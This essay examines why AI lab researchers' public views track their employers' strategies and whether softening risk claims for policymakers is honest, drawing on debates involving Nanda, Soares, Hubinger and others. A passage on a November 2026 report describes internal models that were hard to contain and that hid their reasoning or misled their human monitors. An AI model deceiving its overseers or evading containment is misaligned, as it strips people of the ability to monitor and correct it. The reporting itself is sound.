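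Few applicants would lie so plainly. More often someone will leave a year of work on global poverty off her CV, cite the forum's favourite authors, or describe her 5 per cent as "far too high for comfort" and let the interviewer imagine a larger number. Applicants may also adapt to a preference the employer doesn't have. Simon Jenkins, who founded an effective-altruism group in Birmingham, told Kinstler that he had drifted away after years of failing to get a job at the movement's institutions. Rejected candidates often don't learn why, and a person in his position could easily conclude that he was rejected for his opinions when another candidate just had more experience.

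Practical tests are harder to fake. One anonymous commenter in the PELTIV discussion said that employers in the movement relied on extensive work trials, in which candidates do a sample of the job. A recruiter who marks the work without seeing the candidate's opinions can't select for them directly. But a skills test doesn't show why a candidate wants the job. Cremer once spent a day in Oxford interviewing for Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. She traded alongside other candidates and wondered why nobody asked her anything about herself.

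An interviewer could test how candidates reason, without rewarding particular conclusions, by asking each of them for the best argument against the organisation's strategy. Someone who agrees with the strategy has no advantage, and a sceptic can answer without hiding their doubts. Whoever marks the answers would still have to be fair, which is harder if they wrote the strategy.

An organisation could also measure how much applicants adapt their stated views to match its own. Everyone would start the same application form, and a random half would then read a paragraph stating the organisation's view of AI risk before estimating the risk themselves. Showing the paragraph only after people had started the form would keep it from affecting who applied. With 400 applicants, a difference of more than about 10 percentage points between the two halves in the share giving a high estimate would be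 unlikely to be chance. The paragraph might persuade some applicants, so the organisation should ask them all the same question again, anonymously, after making its hiring decisions. Applicants who were persuaded should still give the higher estimate when it can no longer help them get the job.

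## Why researchers' stated views resemble their employers' strategies

Researchers at AI organisations often hold views that fit what their employers are doing. In an online debate in 2025, an Anthropic employee called humanity's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" but thought their own work on capabilities was probably good on balance, because it gave Anthropic more influence. The company gives much the same reason for building frontier models. An OpenAI employee in the same debate opposed a pause and felt good about speeding up capabilities, because they thought the technology would help more people. It would be very surprising if a researcher at MIRI, whose leaders want a halt, favoured racing ahead.

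Nobody seems to have measured how common this resemblance is. Examples are easy to find, partly because someone who strongly disagrees with an organisation's strategy is unlikely to work there for long.

### Four routes to resemblance

Researchers may join an organisation because they already agree with its strategy, and those who disagree may leave. Staff may also change their minds while working there. Finally, rules and fear may stop them from saying where they disagree. Their statements give a false picture of what they think only in this last case.

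These explanations predict different things about what a researcher thought before joining her employer, what she says in private while working there, and what she says after leaving.

| Route | Before joining | In private, while employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Already agrees with the employer | Agrees | Still agrees |
| Who leaves | Stayers and leavers may both agree at first | Leavers disagree, stayers agree | Leavers say what they were already saying inside |
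| Changes of mind | Disagrees | Agrees | Still agrees, at least for a while |
| Limits on speech | May agree or disagree | Disagrees | Starts to disagree in public |

Suppose a researcher wrote a post saying that the labs should slow down, joined one a month later, and now says publicly that careful people should stay at the front of the race. Given her post, the lab probably didn't hire her for agreeing with it. If she tells her housemate what she now says in public, and keeps saying it after she leaves, she has changed her mind. If she tells her housemate that the race is mad, and says so publicly a month after leaving, her job was keeping her from saying what she thought.

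Few researchers' views are so fully recorded, and what researchers say after leaving an employer is hard to interpret. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He may have felt unable to say this while he worked there, or he may have said it at work for years and left because of it. OpenAI also used to have departing staff sign agreements that restricted their criticism of the company after they left, a practice that came to light in 2024 after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Most people who leave join another organisation with its own strategy, so their new statements may resemble those of their new employer.

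Researchers' views can also resemble their employer's strategy because the researchers persuaded the employer, or because both reacted to the same evidence, such as tests of a model that nobody outside the organization has seen. A researcher persuaded by such tests would have the same record of stated views as one who changed her mind to please her boss. The order in which people changed their views may be the only clue to which explanation is right.

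Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that departures had left only about 16 of some 30 staff working on AGI safety. He didn't think the people who left had coordinated, and said they were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. The count was his own, and some of them presumably left for ordinary reasons. But if the most worried people were the most likely to leave, the remaining staff's views would have come to fit the new strategy without anyone changing their mind, even if the company had originally hired people who agreed with the old one.

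### A debate about speaking out

The 2025 debate was about the fourth route. Two LessWrong users had published a post urging lab employees who feared extinction and would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race to say so publicly. They also wanted influential employees to get their lab to allow such statements without official retaliation, and to announce any refusal. They said everyone else should praise people who joined a lab and spoke out, and be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet.

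The post described how a job can change a researcher's mind without giving her any new evidence. She joins a lab to make it safer. At each point, carrying on as usual seems sensible, and she is a little less free to object than before. Eventually her only remaining argument for staying is that someone worse would replace her. Her values may also shift to justify what she has already done. The two writers suggested that anyone about to join should ask how surprised they would be to end up just getting along. Written, dated answers would give researchers studying conformity a record of earlier views, which they usually lack.

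One writer condensed his many conversations with friends at AI labs into a single anonymous dialogue. In it, he asks a friend to say publicly that an international agreement would be better than the AI race. The friend replies, "I don't think you understand how much face I'd lose with my colleagues." The writer points out that a rule binding every company would hurt the friend's employer less than slowing down alone. The friend accepts the logic but says the vibes are wrong, and later worries about getting fired. If the dialogue is a fair summary, the friends privately agreed with the writer, and embarrassment in front of colleagues held them back at least as much as any rule against speaking out. But he was reconstructing the conversations to support his own proposal.

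Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to do what the post asked. He didn't think a ban was "remotely politically tractable", and he didn't think alignment was so hard that every plan within the current approach was doomed. He added that even if he had agreed with the statements and made them, they would either have gone unnoticed or annoyed people at the lab and reduced his influence there. He wrote that readers could treat his refusal as suspicious, but they should remember that disagreement was also a plausible explanation.

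Nanda is right that researchers may stay silent because they disagree. But he would have kept quiet whether or not he agreed, so no one could have inferred his view from his silence. Readers know what he thinks about a ban only because he explained it, and most lab researchers have never written such an explanation.

### What companies let researchers say

Nanda also described how he thought large companies handle the press. A company lets employees talk to journalists or go on podcasts only if it trusts them not to say things that lead to hostile headlines. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and a host who hopes to interview other people from the same lab has a reason to agree. A researcher can still raise an alarming idea in jargon, for example by saying "self exfiltration" to mean a model escaping from its data centre.

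He guessed that someone who ignored these limits would probably just lose permission to speak to the media. He thought she might be fired if she repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, and made inflammatory statements that embarrassed the company, but he wasn't sure. He was describing his general impression of big companies and did not quote any written DeepMind policy. He thought speaking to the media without permission was much more serious than posting something provocative that went viral. If so, a lab researcher's own posts are stronger evidence of what she believes than an approved podcast interview.

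Nanda accepted that people who assumed he was speaking his mind fully on a recent podcast might have drawn some wrong conclusions, and he felt "kinda sad" about that. He thought listeners should generally expect a company's representative to hold something back.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the harm was much greater. He distinguished between saying there is a lot of risk and saying "please shut everyone down including me", and several elected officials had told him they noticed that the second was missing. He thought most people who listen to alignment podcasts hear the scientists' cheerful optimism and conclude that the scientists have things under control. He suggested that a researcher who believed the race was crazy and that stopping would be better could say so briefly at the start or end of an interview and spend the rest of it on her work. If her lab withdrew permission to give interviews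 over such a remark, he thought she should probably leave and say why.

Nanda answered that a press office's decisions reveal little about the rest of a company, because the people who approve interviews are there to protect its image, while others decide which safety techniques to use or what to do in an emergency. Soares agreed that large companies can be incoherent in this way, and said that a warning from the press office would be a good opportunity to find out what senior people thought. Much of their dispute is about whether a quiet researcher gains influence that matters. Nanda believed that his own presence at DeepMind was good for the world. Neither could name a decision that a quiet researcher had changed and an outspoken one couldn't have.

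Other lab staff had different experiences. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that he had been "repeatedly loud and explicit" about how bad it was to race to superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe. The Anthropic employee regularly said such things at work and felt they hadn't suffered much for it, but didn't expect the same to be true at other labs. They thought a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a big improvement on the present course, which went well beyond anything Anthropic was asking for. They had also concluded that they should keep building models for Anthropic. An employee may suffer less for calling the race mad if she doesn't go on to tell her own company to drop out.

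A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI. In hindsight, there was often nothing concrete to fear. For a while this person hardly cared whether they left OpenAI, but they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them. Rules can't fully explain that kind of silence, and relaxing them might do little to end it.

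The post's proposal would also have created the opposite pressure, to speak out. One commenter called it an attempted threat by proxy, because it called for other people to think less of lab staff who stayed silent. Another warned that once speaking out became a norm, peer pressure would push people into statements more extreme than their views. If the proposal had worked, a lab researcher's public support for a ban would have become weaker evidence that she wanted one.

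### OpenAI's economic research

Nanda and Soares were arguing about interviews and public statements, but a company can also limit what its researchers publish. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, the economics researcher Tom Cunningham had left in September after growing frustrated with limits on publishing. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had recently left.

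Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control. This reporting line would give an economist reason to expect interference, but it isn't evidence that Lehane ever stopped a paper.

OpenAI replied that its economists still published rigorous, policy-relevant analysis. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* also summarises a memo by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, written after Cunningham left. Kwon said OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it does not settle whether OpenAI held findings back.

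The alleged bias was in which findings OpenAI published. Nobody in these accounts says that it made its economists publish anything false. Suppose a team finishes five gloomy studies and five cheerful ones, and the company publishes all the cheerful ones but only two of the gloomy ones. All seven papers could be sound, and their authors could believe every word. But 71 per cent of the published studies would be cheerful, compared with half of those the team finished.

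OpenAI's later publications don't settle the matter. In April 2026 its economists released a study finding that 18 per cent of American jobs were at relatively higher risk of being eliminated in the near term, which Morningstar presented as pushing back against gloomier forecasts. The report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, warned against "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". A team with complete freedom might well have written the same thing. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* explains how the economists choose their topics, but to check this account, an outsider would need a list of the studies they began and never published.

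A heavy review process can also limit what researchers publish, even when no one objects to their conclusions. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 because the constraints on publishing had "become too much". He said the company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he thought important. Fortune (2024) described a clearer case of disapproval, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

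Cunningham's case involves two of the four routes. If he was right, limits on publishing hid some disagreement from the public. He objected to the limits and then left. He now works at METR, where his complaint is probably less unusual. He is an economist and the findings were about jobs, so the case is only indirect evidence about alignment researchers.

### Achiam's remark

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, worked on a subject closer to alignment, and he criticised the company publicly while he still worked there. On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy non-profit with three full-time staff, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California law on transparency in frontier AI. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and, separately, Calvin. Calvin said the company had used its court case with Elon Musk as a pretext for targeting critics (Fortune, 2025).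 Kwon played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in that case (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*).

Achiam responded on X, in a personal capacity, that "this doesn't seem great", after saying the remark was "possibly a risk to my whole career". The Decoder reported that he also thought OpenAI had a legitimate reason to take part in debates about regulation.

The criticism was very mild for something that might end a career. If a senior employee whose job was to look after the company's mission saw that risk, junior colleagues probably had at least as much to fear. But his words are evidence of what he expected and don't show that OpenAI would have punished him. Mentioning the risk also gave him some protection, because firing him afterwards would have shown that he was right about it.

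Achiam was criticising his employer's conduct. Gao, who worked at the same company, had loudly criticised the race to superintelligence without mentioning any risk to his career. Two people are far too few to establish a pattern, but criticising one's own employer may well be more frightening than predicting a catastrophe for which every company would share responsibility.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

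When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, his other employer. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, so he was not an alignment researcher. In his resignation thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, he said that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his account, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that they had to win the race themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

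Coxon, who unlike most other critics had worked at both companies, thought the staff of each tended to hold the views its strategy required. This was only his impression, and he gave it while explaining why he had left.

His own career illustrates two of the routes. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He then left because he disagreed with what the company was doing, and his departure made the remaining staff, on average, very slightly more supportive of its strategy. He told Axios' reporters that he left two months before any of his equity vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so it is hard to see the resignation as a way of promoting Anthropic's shares.

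Coxon had signed the July letter, which asked only for government support in developing ways to slow down. Six weeks later, he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Either his job had restrained him or his opinion had hardened over the summer. In his thread, he accused senior colleagues of toning down their fears for the press, but he didn't say whether he had done so himself.

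Two Anthropic team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly backed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread that he said was in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour.

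Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach 2 trillion dollars. Two of its managers could still say these things, which is strong evidence against the idea that lab staff can't talk about extinction. Hubinger also didn't need Coxon to speak first, since in the 2025 debate Soares had already named "Evan" as someone who could apparently call for a stop and still work at Anthropic.

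Hubinger and Marks did not, however, endorse Coxon's judgement that the company was irresponsible. Hubinger wrote that he believed it was "trying its best". In a follow-up, he cited Anthropic's Risk Report and agreed that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improved themselves, and Anthropic had also said that this self-improvement was happening faster than it had expected. Marks said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear is also part of Anthropic's own case for building.

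All four routes could produce this pattern. People who think Anthropic is doing its best are more likely to join it, and people who decide that it isn't are more likely to leave. Working there may have persuaded Hubinger and Marks that their colleagues were sincere, which they were in a good position to judge. Or they may have felt free to discuss extinction but less free to call their employer reckless. Nothing they published distinguishes between these explanations. An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff on whether the company is acting responsibly, repeated with those who have since left, would be better evidence.

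### The November report

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, provides evidence of disagreement between staff and executives at the two companies. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with their internal debates. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models were difficult or even impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning or gave their human monitors a misleading version of it.

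Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and several feared that executives would put profits before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The companies' replies were closer to their employees' worries than one might expect. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an objection to one of the remedies its own staff were discussing. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the report did not name any of the employees or include a response from executives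 to the specific charge about profits.

The views of two dozen people don't show how many of their thousands of colleagues agree. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't, and Mills drew partly on sources outside the companies for the debate over releasing and training models. Still, Mills's reporting is better evidence of real disagreement than the September posts, because some of the employees criticised their executives and rejected the plan to keep training larger models, which is the core of both companies' strategies.

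They criticised their executives anonymously, whereas Hubinger and Marks had discussed extinction under their own names. We would expect this if researchers faced limits on what they could say, but there is another good reason for anonymity. Anyone who describes how an unreleased model behaved in a test is probably disclosing confidential information, and could lose their job for that regardless of what they think of the executives. A fairer comparison would use opinions that reveal nothing confidential, such as whether labs should stop training new models.

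### Whether staff and leaders moved together

Staff seem to contradict their employers much less when their statements are compared with those of their leaders. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, who thought a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Hubinger then quoted it on X, writing that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic's prospectus for investors listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees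 alarmed*, so an employee who mentioned extinction after its release was repeating a document approved by the company's lawyers.

These events refute the narrower claim that labs make their staff sound calm, but not the claim that researchers' views resemble their employers'. In September the leaders and the named researchers were worried about much the same thing, and all of them favoured some kind of restraint.

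The order of events gives little support to the idea that staff simply followed their leaders. Pachocki spoke before Coxon, but Hubinger and Marks gave their warnings several days before Amodei published his essay. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, said that attitudes among the people he knew at labs had begun to shift in June, as they watched models become more persistent and capable in internal tests. This is only one person's impression, but if he is right, staff and leaders probably came to similar views because they were reacting to the same models, which would not be a sign of conformity.

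Staff may have influenced leaders as well. In 2025 Soares predicted that if researchers spoke plainly, lab heads might find it easier to do the same. The sequence of events at Anthropic fits his prediction, though Amodei was probably already writing a long essay before Coxon resigned, and he had signed a statement about extinction in 2023. In the same exchange, Nanda predicted that fewer than 50 lab employees would publicly call for every lab, including their own, to be shut down. More than a thousand people signed the July letter, but they called for much less, so it doesn't show that Nanda was wrong.

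Whether staff views resemble their employer's strategy also depends on whether that strategy is judged by the company's statements or its actions. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and he accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. On 28 August, nine days before Pachocki's warning, OpenAI had also begun training a model much more powerful than its latest public one. A researcher who asks to slow down therefore agrees with her leaders' statements but disagrees with at least some of her company's actions. Because her leaders' own statements also conflict with those actions, she can speak more easily, but it is harder to tell whether she is dissenting.

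A change in the leaders' stated views would be more revealing. Suppose Anthropic's executives, who now answer to public shareholders, announce next year that the danger has receded. If their evidence is good, university researchers should become less worried too. If only Anthropic's staff say they are less worried, and an anonymous survey finds them as worried as before, the company is affecting what they say. If the survey also finds them less worried, the company has affected what they think, or the most worried have left.

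Someone could start a slower test now, because many alignment researchers wrote about AI risk online before they joined a lab. The test would take 60 of them, remove names and dates from their posts, and ask readers to rate how strongly each post favours slowing down AI development. If the early posts already match the future employer's position, the resemblance comes mostly from who joins. If the posts move towards that position only after the researchers start work, and move further than university researchers' posts over the same years, the job changed either what they believe or what they say. The comparison with university researchers is needed because events in 2026 gave everyone reasons to change their minds. The 60 would have to include people who later left their lab, or the test would miss those who disagreed most.

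## Stating milder risks to keep credibility with policymakers

Researchers sometimes state a milder or narrower concern than the one they hold, even when no employer or friend is holding them back, because they think officials are more likely to act on it. This is strategic moderation. For example, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone may tell a senator only that it could help terrorists, because she thinks he will stop listening if she tells him the rest.

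A researcher might describe only milder risks as a strategy, out of embarrassment, or because her company limits what she can say. If it is a strategy, she should change it when she learns that it doesn't work, but an embarrassed researcher may keep giving the mild version to senators who would have welcomed the stronger one.

### Four ways to moderate

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 per cent and worries most about AI taking over. An official asks what she thinks of the danger.

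| What she does | What she says | What he may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a milder concern | "AI could help someone build a bioweapon." | Bioweapons are her main worry |
| Answers vaguely | "It's very hard to know." | She has no estimate |
| Lowers the number | "Perhaps 10 per cent." | She puts the risk at 10 per cent |
| Denies the belief | "No, AI won't take over." | A takeover doesn't worry her |

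The first two answers are true and the last two are false, but people disagree about whether the true ones are honest. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour took the strictest view in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wrote that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, whatever your intention. By that standard, all four answers could be lies.

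Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, was more lenient. In the discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, he described advisers who promote regulation by warning about bioweapons. He thought they sincerely feared bioweapons but feared an AI takeover more, and didn't mention a takeover because that risk was harder to defend. He didn't call this lying, since people in politics normally leave a lot unsaid. He thought it would become a lie if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed. He guessed that many of them would do that, but had no specific evidence.

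Another commenter cited a Senate hearing at which Senator Peters asked what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, answered, "I don't know. I think it's a really difficult question." He then listed useful measures, such as outside audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. The commenter thought the answer misrepresented what Matheny believed. Someone else replied that the senator had ended by asking how fast things were moving, so Matheny may have meant only that he didn't know the timing. A third person, who noted that the senator had asked about "apocalyptic" risks and that two other witnesses had just played them down, thought Matheny had hidden his view but had not lied.

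All three were guessing at what Matheny privately thought. An honest person with no firm estimate would also say "I don't know", so vagueness is the hardest kind of moderation for outsiders to detect.

### Hinton's lower figure

Geoffrey Hinton has also given a lower estimate than his own, but for a different reason. In a 2024 recording he said he thought the existential risk was more than 50 per cent, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". After taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20 per cent. ZME Science reports that he gave the same range on BBC Radio 4.

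This is deference, a form of informational influence. Hinton also gave the higher number and explained the gap, which someone trying to seem moderate would probably avoid. Both figures can be sincere, since one is his own impression and the other is his conclusion after considering other people's views.

Deference can still mislead people who collect expert opinions. Suppose five experts privately put the risk at 50, 5, 5, 5 and 5 per cent, an average of 14. If the first reports that average instead of his own 50, anyone who averages the five public figures gets about 7, because this counts the other four opinions twice. A survey should therefore ask experts for both their own estimate and the one they reach after deferring to others.

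### The argument for moderation

The argument for strategic moderation is that extreme claims alienate listeners, that lost credibility is slow to return, and that modest measures still reduce the danger. Leahy and Gabe had met many people who reasoned roughly this way. These people would have liked progress towards AGI to stop but thought this infeasible, so they advocated something feasible. They kept quiet about their real preference so that officials would take the proposal seriously.

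Officials do have reasons to stop listening. They see far more proposals than they can study, and Tyre said they judge an idea quickly, partly by who else supports it. He had heard second-hand that an effective altruist in Washington lost standing by speaking openly about superintelligence.

Tyre also explained how the damage can last and spread to other people. In his example, some young effective altruists meet congressional staff and propose that AI developers should need a licence, without knowing which politicians matter or what could pass. The staff are polite, then laugh about the meeting over drinks. When an established group brings a very similar proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with fools. Tyre thought this effect was real. But the young people fail because they don't understand Congress, so the example is a better argument for learning how Congress works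 than for keeping quiet about extinction.

A modest measure, such as a rule requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, could help whether legislators passed it because they feared terrorists or the models themselves.

Even if all three premises are true, moderation may not be worth it. Suppose a mild briefing persuades 60 of 100 legislators and a blunt one persuades 35. A bill needs 51 votes, so only the mild briefing leads to a law this year. But that law may be too weak to matter, and the 35 who understand the danger after a blunt briefing may persuade another 16 colleagues by next year. Whether to moderate depends on how much time is left and how much a weak law achieves, and safety researchers disagree about both.

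### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI rejected most of this argument in June 2025, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thought many people who understood the danger, especially in Washington, were "far too cowardly" in how they talked about it.

Soares used "cowardice" to criticize what people said, and he had no objection to politeness. One of his examples was telling people that AI deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small", when the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. In his view, a speaker can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree and offer to work with him on other issues, as long as she has said what she thinks the real problem is. Soares also called it courageous for someone building superintelligence to say that all AI companies should ideally shut down, if he believes it.

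Soares's main anecdote was about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI improving itself and "superintelligence wiping us completely off the map", which he thought could start in as little as three years. Soares later added that the other guests had been surprised, and that they spoke more plainly at subsequent meetings he attended.

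He also described the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was about to publish with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They had asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People they could reach only through distant connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly endorsed it too. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment.

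Soares suspected that people mistake their own discomfort for evidence about their audience. Someone who would feel awkward saying that AI might kill everyone concludes that listeners would react badly, so she never says it and never finds out. If she does say it, she sounds ashamed, and her listener adopts her attitude. Soares therefore didn't count the failure of an apologetic warning as evidence that frank warnings fail.

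This is plausible, but it makes Soares's view hard to refute, because he could blame almost any bad reception on the speaker's manner. In a fairer test, researchers would write down before each meeting how they expect an official to react to a plain statement of their views. If officials regularly react better than predicted, the researchers are too timid. The dinner is one such case, but Soares chose it as his example, so it may not be typical.

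In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gave further reasons against raising milder concerns instead. Arguments about a problem the speaker secretly thinks is minor tend to sound slightly wrong, and listeners notice. He added that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorists won't stop companies from building superintelligence. He also thought there might be too little time to start officials on familiar problems and lead them gradually to the real one.

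### Replies to Soares

One reader who recommended the post found its argument only moderately convincing, because so much depended on how Soares had collected the endorsements. Authors work hard to get strong ones. Soares listed seven endorsers with backgrounds in government, including Bernanke, but described them by posts they had left, whereas a policy adviser has to persuade officials who are still in office. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had agreed to do so publicly.

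That difference suggests some legislators were censoring themselves too. Officials may be more willing to hear about extinction than advisers think, but unwilling to agree publicly. A frank adviser could therefore be well received in a meeting and still not win the official's vote.

An endorsement doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, endorsed the book even though he was sceptical that the current path would lead to extinction. He thought its proposals deserved serious consideration. His response is good evidence that people who doubt a blunt claim can still take seriously the proposals that come with it.

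Soares suggested that people get so absorbed in whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent that they sound unsure even about whether the situation is reckless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that this form of timidity was common and couldn't think of anyone who spoke to officials that way for that reason. He thought the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, were quite happy to say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced so few constraints. Another commenter found this hard to believe and said few people consistently speak with conviction when the stakes feel high.

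Shlegeris also warned against treating contested claims as obvious. Listeners who hear a surprising claim presented that way may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they may feel unable to ask why anyone should believe it. Shlegeris recommended stating concerns plainly while showing which ones a newcomer might reasonably doubt. For example, he tried to signal that it was easier to accept that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our stuff. He admitted that people had criticised one of his talks for treating strange beliefs as obvious. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend something was obvious when they thought it wasn't.

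Some people sound moderate because their views are moderate. One commenter put the risk at about 25 per cent and said he couldn't honestly tell officials that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it could make things much worse. He compared making that demand to the way Iranian leftists confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. Another commenter disagreed with the title of Soares's book but agreed that people should work out what they actually believe and say it without shame.

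Blunt language also put off at least one participant in the discussion. One commenter argued that courage required calling people who build AGI evil, and others debated whether Adolf Eichmann was a useful comparison. Boaz Barak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and had preordered Soares's book, said that such comparisons did not make him want to engage with the people making them. He was objecting to a moral accusation, though, and said he took the risk from AI very seriously.

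### SB 1047

Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from it. In Soares's summary, the bill "more-or-less" required AI companies to file annual safety reports. During the drafting, Soares advised making it much more explicit about extinction and giving it stronger powers. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The friend thought the veto showed that Soares's advice had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares pointed to later remarks by Senator Ted Cruz, who thought regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who thought it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both men treated AI as an ordinary new industry. Soares thought this was partly the bill's fault, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask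 for annual reports. He conceded that he and his friend had each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill openly designed around the threat of extinction. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he admitted this could be hindsight. He thought the real bill had led people to believe that annual reports could more or less deal with the problem. Shlegeris thought that bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of what he wanted.

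California later enacted the milder SB 53, which fits the friend's view that a weaker bill could pass. Its passage doesn't settle the more important disagreement over whether a weaker bill was worth passing.

The right approach may also have changed over time. When strong endorsements of the book came in, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept. But the friend still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because frankness that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023. Someone who had written a report on AI, mostly in 2023, agreed. They had met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI", and thought pushing further would have been counterproductive then. By 2025 they thought Soares was right. Shlegeris attributed the change almost entirely to more capable AI, while Soares partly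 credited people who had spoken bluntly to officials. If Soares is right, people who moderated their claims in 2023 were relying on others to make frankness safer.

### Is moderation lying?

Leahy and Gabe had argued more harshly for frankness two years earlier. They thought AGI progress should already have stopped, and that many people in AI safety privately agreed but publicly endorsed "responsible scaling policies", which are company commitments to add safeguards, or pause, as models become more dangerous. When Leahy and Gabe asked politicians and investors for a halt, they often heard that most of the safety community disagreed, so each person who moderated their public views made it harder for others to be frank.

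They called this "lying for personal gain" and singled out Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the policies, as "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. A colleague of his objected that Leahy and Gabe had accused him of bad faith with very little evidence, and that such accusations make it almost impossible to continue the discussion.

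Christiano had been open about his estimates. That autumn, a campaign group called ControlAI hired a truck to drive around London's Parliament Square showing a video of him giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an overall 50 per cent chance of doom. The back of the truck carried a message attacking responsible scaling. Some people thought ControlAI was attacking Christiano too, while others thought it was just citing him as an authority. Researchers who give frank estimates in public can't control who uses them or for what purpose.

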